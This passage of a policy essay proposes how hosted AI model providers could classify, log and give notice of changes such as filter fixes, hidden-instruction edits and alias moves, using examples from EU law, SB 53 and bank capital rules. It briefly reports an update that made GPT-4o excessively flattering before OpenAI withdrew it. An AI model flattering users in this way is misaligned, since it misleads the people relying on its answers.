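The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or job applicants, use a stricter test. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that wasn't foreseen in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a company that sells software for screening job applications and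 replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, significantly affecting accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on whether such updates were foreseen in the original assessment, so companies have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can.

CERRE suggests that EU guidance distinguish changes to the model, the surrounding system and the safeguards, and list examples that do and don't count. European guidance on medical device software already has such lists. Similar lists would help a bank classify a change it knew about. But a bank that builds its credit system on a hosted model has a duty to reassess the system, and it depends on the provider for information about changes to the model.

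CERRE describes a similar problem in a hospital. One system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the scores to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. If the supplier of the first system recalibrates its scores as planned, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), these duties will start in December 2027 and will cover systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after that date. It seems unclear whether a provider's unannounced change to a hosted model would count as a change in the design of the bank's system.

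California's SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. Because the law concerns catastrophic risks, a developer could reasonably decide that an edit to a hidden instruction doesn't qualify.

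| Change | EU rules for general-purpose models | EU rules for high-risk systems | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent filter fix | No new model | Possibly a substantial modification | Probably no new report |
| Lower precision | No new model | Only if it affects compliance and the assessment didn't foresee it | Probably no new report |
| Edited hidden instruction | No new model | Possibly, if it alters performance or risk enough | Probably no new report |
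| Alias moved to a new snapshot | Documentation for the snapshot if it counts as a new model | Borderline, as in CERRE's example | Possibly a report when the snapshot is released, but none when the alias moves |

None of these laws gives the customer a fixed period of warning before the change.

### An illustrative scheme with three tiers

Abraham and Bucknall would replace vague terms such as "material change" with triggers tied to specific kinds of change. A large shift in a model's capabilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. A provider that changed a component, such as a system prompt, filter or router, would have to log the change within a set time. Abraham and Bucknall offer numerical thresholds only as examples.

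The EU's three tiers for changes to banks' capital models suggest a way to attach notice to such triggers. No authority supervises AI providers closely enough to approve their largest changes, as bank supervisors do, but customers can make their own decisions if the old version stays available while they test the new one. A scheme for hosted models might look like this, with invented thresholds and periods:

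| Tier | Test | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | The average score changes by at least 2 points, or any task's score by at least 10 | Give the new version a new name and keep the old one available for 90 days |
| Warn | Any task's score changes by at least 3 points | Give 30 days' notice |
| Record | Any other change | Add a dated entry to a public log within two days |

Suppose a standards body publishes a test set of 5,000 questions, with 1,000 for each of five tasks. Let $d_k$ be the change in the percentage of acceptable answers on task $k$. The provider runs the test before and after a change and calculates

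$$a = \left|\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} d_k\right| \qquad\qquad m = \max_k |d_k|.$$

The first number is the size of the average change, and the second is the largest change on any task. They serve roughly the same purposes as the two ratios in the capital rules, but they include both improvements and declines, because a model that is better on average can still break a customer's product.

All the scores below are invented.

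| Change | Summaries | Reading documents | Maths | Programming | Life sciences | $a$ | $m$ | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent filter fix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −12 | 2.4 | 12 | Replace |
| Lower precision | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Record |
| Edited hidden instruction | −6 | +2 | +1 | +2 | +1 | 0 | 6 | Warn |
| Alias moved to a new snapshot | +3 | +4 | +6 | +5 | −1 | 3.4 | 6 | Replace |

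The filter fix scores in the top tier, but a provider can't leave the old version running for 90 days if people are using it to get help with a biological weapon. Those people would also learn from advance notice how long they had left. The scheme therefore needs an exception that lets the provider act immediately and notify customers afterwards. A toxicology laboratory whose requests were failing could learn why from a notice that the provider had tightened its life sciences filter at a certain time. An attacker would learn little more from that notice than from the refusals themselves.

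Facchini found that Anthropic has already disclosed a change of this kind, in a dated statement that it redeployed Claude Fable 5 on July 1, 2026 with a new safety filter and the same weights. A provider might be tempted to call routine changes urgent, so it should have to state why a change is urgent. If publishing the reason would be dangerous, the provider should have to give it to an auditor in confidence.

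**Lower precision.** The test is too weak to detect this change reliably. Suppose that chance alone alters 10% of the grades between two runs of an unchanged model. The difference on a task with 1,000 questions then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{1{,}000}} = 0.01,$$

or one percentage point, so a fall of 0.9 points in maths could easily be noise. It is simpler to require a log entry whenever the provider changes the precision. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI already publishes the precision of individual models, while the six other hosting companies they examined don't. Disclosure is clearly practical.

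**The edited hidden instruction.** The average change is zero, but summaries become six points worse. The insurer gets 30 days' notice only because the scheme also counts changes on individual tasks. The provider may regard the wording of its instruction as a trade secret, but it can announce, without quoting the instruction, that it is telling the model to give shorter answers. If a dispute depends on the wording, an auditor could read it in confidence. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and potential buyers, and suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on site.

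A fixed waiting period would also delay improvements. The provider must at least be able to undo a bad change immediately, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

When a provider moves an alias to a new snapshot, that snapshot already has its own name, so the provider can meet the top tier's requirements by leaving the old snapshot available. It also needs to announce when the alias will move and what it will point to. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of nine providers publish a central list of the snapshots behind their aliases. They counted ten documented releases in 19 months behind DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat. Two weeks' notice, which Google already promises for its "latest" aliases, may be enough for a name that customers know will move. If a provider redirects a name it has described as stable, it should have to meet all of the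 top tier's requirements.

### Where the sorting fails

The capital thresholds work because regulators have agreed on a unit. A fall of €10 million in risk-weighted mortgages and one of €10 million in risk-weighted business loans make a fall of €20 million. Nobody has agreed how many points in programming make up for one lost in summarising. In the example of the hidden instruction, the five tasks count equally and the average change is zero. If summaries counted for half the total and the other tasks for an eighth each, the average would become

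$$0.5 \times (-6) + 0.125 \times (2 + 1 + 2 + 1) = -2.25,$$

and the same edit would move from the middle tier to the top one. A provider and its customers could argue about the weights indefinitely.

Looking at each task separately helps only if the task resembles the customer's. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 texts in the summarising task are insurance complaints. An edit lowers the share of acceptable complaint summaries from 90% to 60% and leaves the other summaries unchanged. The score for the whole task falls by only

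$$\frac{50}{1{,}000} \times 30 = 1.5 \text{ points}.$$

The provider would only have to log the edit, even though the insurer's product had become almost useless. The insurer would be entitled to advance notice only if the share fell by 60 points, to 30%.

Facchini found a real case in which the choice of measure mattered just as much. Among the founders that DeepSeek's older model chose to fund, those from elite universities got about €30,400 more on average, compared with €9,400 more from its successor, tested a year later. Under a rule based on that gap, the change would have counted as a large improvement. But the newer model was 33 percentage points more likely to fund founders from elite universities than other founders, compared with 7 points for the older one. When rejected founders are counted as receiving nothing, the average gap rose from about €31,400 to €75,100.

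A published test can also lose its value once providers train models to do well on it. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or giving approved testers a private set. But customers can't repeat a test if its questions are private, and changing the questions makes scores harder to compare over time.

These problems are a reason to classify changes mainly by lists of change types. Any change to the weights behind a fixed model name would belong in the top tier, and any change to precision, hidden instructions, filters or routing would at least go in the log. Test scores could move a change up a tier but never down, serving as a backstop like the thresholds in the capital rules. The insurer would then get at least a log entry for the edit that ruined its complaint summaries, whatever the test scores were.

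### Logs and version records

If a provider reports every small edit, customers may stop reading the reports. Evidence from bank notices suggests that this is a serious problem for individuals, but companies can have software read a changelog. The insurer's software could ignore entries about other models and rerun the insurer's tests whenever an entry concerned the snapshot the insurer used. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of nine providers publish a changelog, but only two mark changes relevant to safety and only two offer a version that software can read.

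Facchini proposes that every response identify the model the customer requested, the model that answered and a code for the configuration, and advises customers to treat a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed code as a reason for a new audit. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, already identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. A customer can record the hash when testing a model and later check that it is calling the same version. A provider could still falsify the fields Facchini proposes, but if the law required them, false entries would be punishable.

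Version records would also make gradual updates safer. Juneja and Sane want banks to try AI updates on a few cases first and to keep a tested way to return to the old version. If a provider similarly sent 5% of requests to a new version, the insurer would receive answers from both versions on the same day. It could compare them if every answer carried a version code, but otherwise it might notice only that its summaries had become less consistent.

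### Minimum support periods and the cost of old models

OpenAI announced in March 2023 that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that many academics used in their research, three days later. After protests, it kept the model available to researchers. A minimum support period would prevent such sudden losses, but old models take up hardware that could serve newer ones. Suppose one copy of a large model needs 16 processors at $3 an hour each. Running it all year would cost

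$$16 \times \$3 \times 8{,}760 \approx \$420{,}000,$$

even if hardly anyone used it. That is a small sum for Anthropic or Google, but ten such models would cost a small provider more than $4 million a year. The old models might also need new filters as people found ways around their safeguards, so a promise to keep the weights fixed can't extend to the filters.

Developers sometimes stop offering a model well before it stops being useful. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon Bedrock scheduled Claude 3 Haiku to remain available for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API. Bedrock's retirement date for one Cohere model was about 11 months later than Cohere's own. The developers may have had good commercial reasons to stop, but another company could evidently keep the models running.

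A modest rule could require providers to keep stable models available for at least a year after release and to give six months' notice before retiring them. Anthropic already sets its earliest retirement dates about a year after release, and OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice, so the rule would mainly make these policies binding. Anthropic would have to triple its 60-day minimum notice, and Google would have to set a minimum notice period for stable models for the first time. An annual audit would still expire early if a customer commissioned it shortly before the provider announced the model's retirement.

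Large companies can absorb such costs more easily than small ones, so the rule could entrench the large ones. Lawmakers could exempt small providers, as SB 53 does for some of its duties, but a complete exemption would cover many hosts of open-weight models, which accounted for nearly all the suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found. It would make more sense to exempt small hosts from the support period but still require them to keep a log. If a host drops an open-weight model, customers can often find the same weights elsewhere, whereas a closed model may have no other supplier.

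### Escrow for retired models

Companies that buy important software sometimes have the supplier deposit its source code with an independent agent, who releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. To preserve retired models, providers could similarly deposit the weights, the serving software and the hidden instructions, and a court or regulator could order a test run in a dispute. In the case of the refused loan, an expert could then send the payslip to the old snapshot many times and see how often it misread the income.

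Ordinary software escrow is risky for advanced models because every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target, and a thief could strip out the safeguards. For the most capable models, it would be safer to leave the weights with the provider and require it to run approved tests under an auditor's supervision. Anthropic already preserves its released models, so a right to supervised tests would cost it much less than keeping every old model in service. That right wouldn't help if the provider went bankrupt, so the law would also need to assign custody of the weights.

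### Which financial rules carry over

The 45-day notice for changes to credit card terms could apply to hosted models with some changes. Cardholders can understand a higher fee by reading the letter and need time to leave, but customers of a hosted model need time to test a new version because they can judge it only by using it. The notice period is therefore much less useful to them unless both the old and new versions are available during it. The cardholder's right to reject a new fee would become a right to stay on the old snapshot until its retirement date. The exception for urgent security changes in the US rules on electronic transfers could apply almost unchanged.

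Supervisory approval of capital models does not transfer to language model services, because it depends on an agreed unit, a supervisor with the right to see the model and a public interest in keeping banks solvent. Requiring approval for prompt edits would delay thousands of harmless changes, and the supervisor would know no better than the provider how they affected the insurer. Some details of the capital rules would still be useful, such as the EU's ban on splitting a large change into several small ones. An AI provider could also keep a history of changes to each model, as banks are expected to do under the US guidance, so that customers could see the combined effect of ten small edits.

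Quarterly reports like those that stock exchanges send to the SEC would not work as notice to customers, because an AI provider can release and replace a model within a quarter. Google replaced gemini-3.7-flash eight weeks after releasing it. If a government created a supervisor for AI providers, quarterly reports could help the supervisor decide what to inspect.

The US incident notice rule, which requires a bank's supplier to report serious disruption to its service, could apply to hosted models with one important change. Disruption would have to include wrong answers as well as missing ones, since Anthropic's servers kept responding throughout the faults of 2025. The duty to give notice would begin only once the provider had confirmed a fault, so it couldn't have shortened the weeks before Anthropic found the misrouting. But it could have given customers a short warning before the full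 explanation, and they could then have rechecked the answers they received during those weeks.
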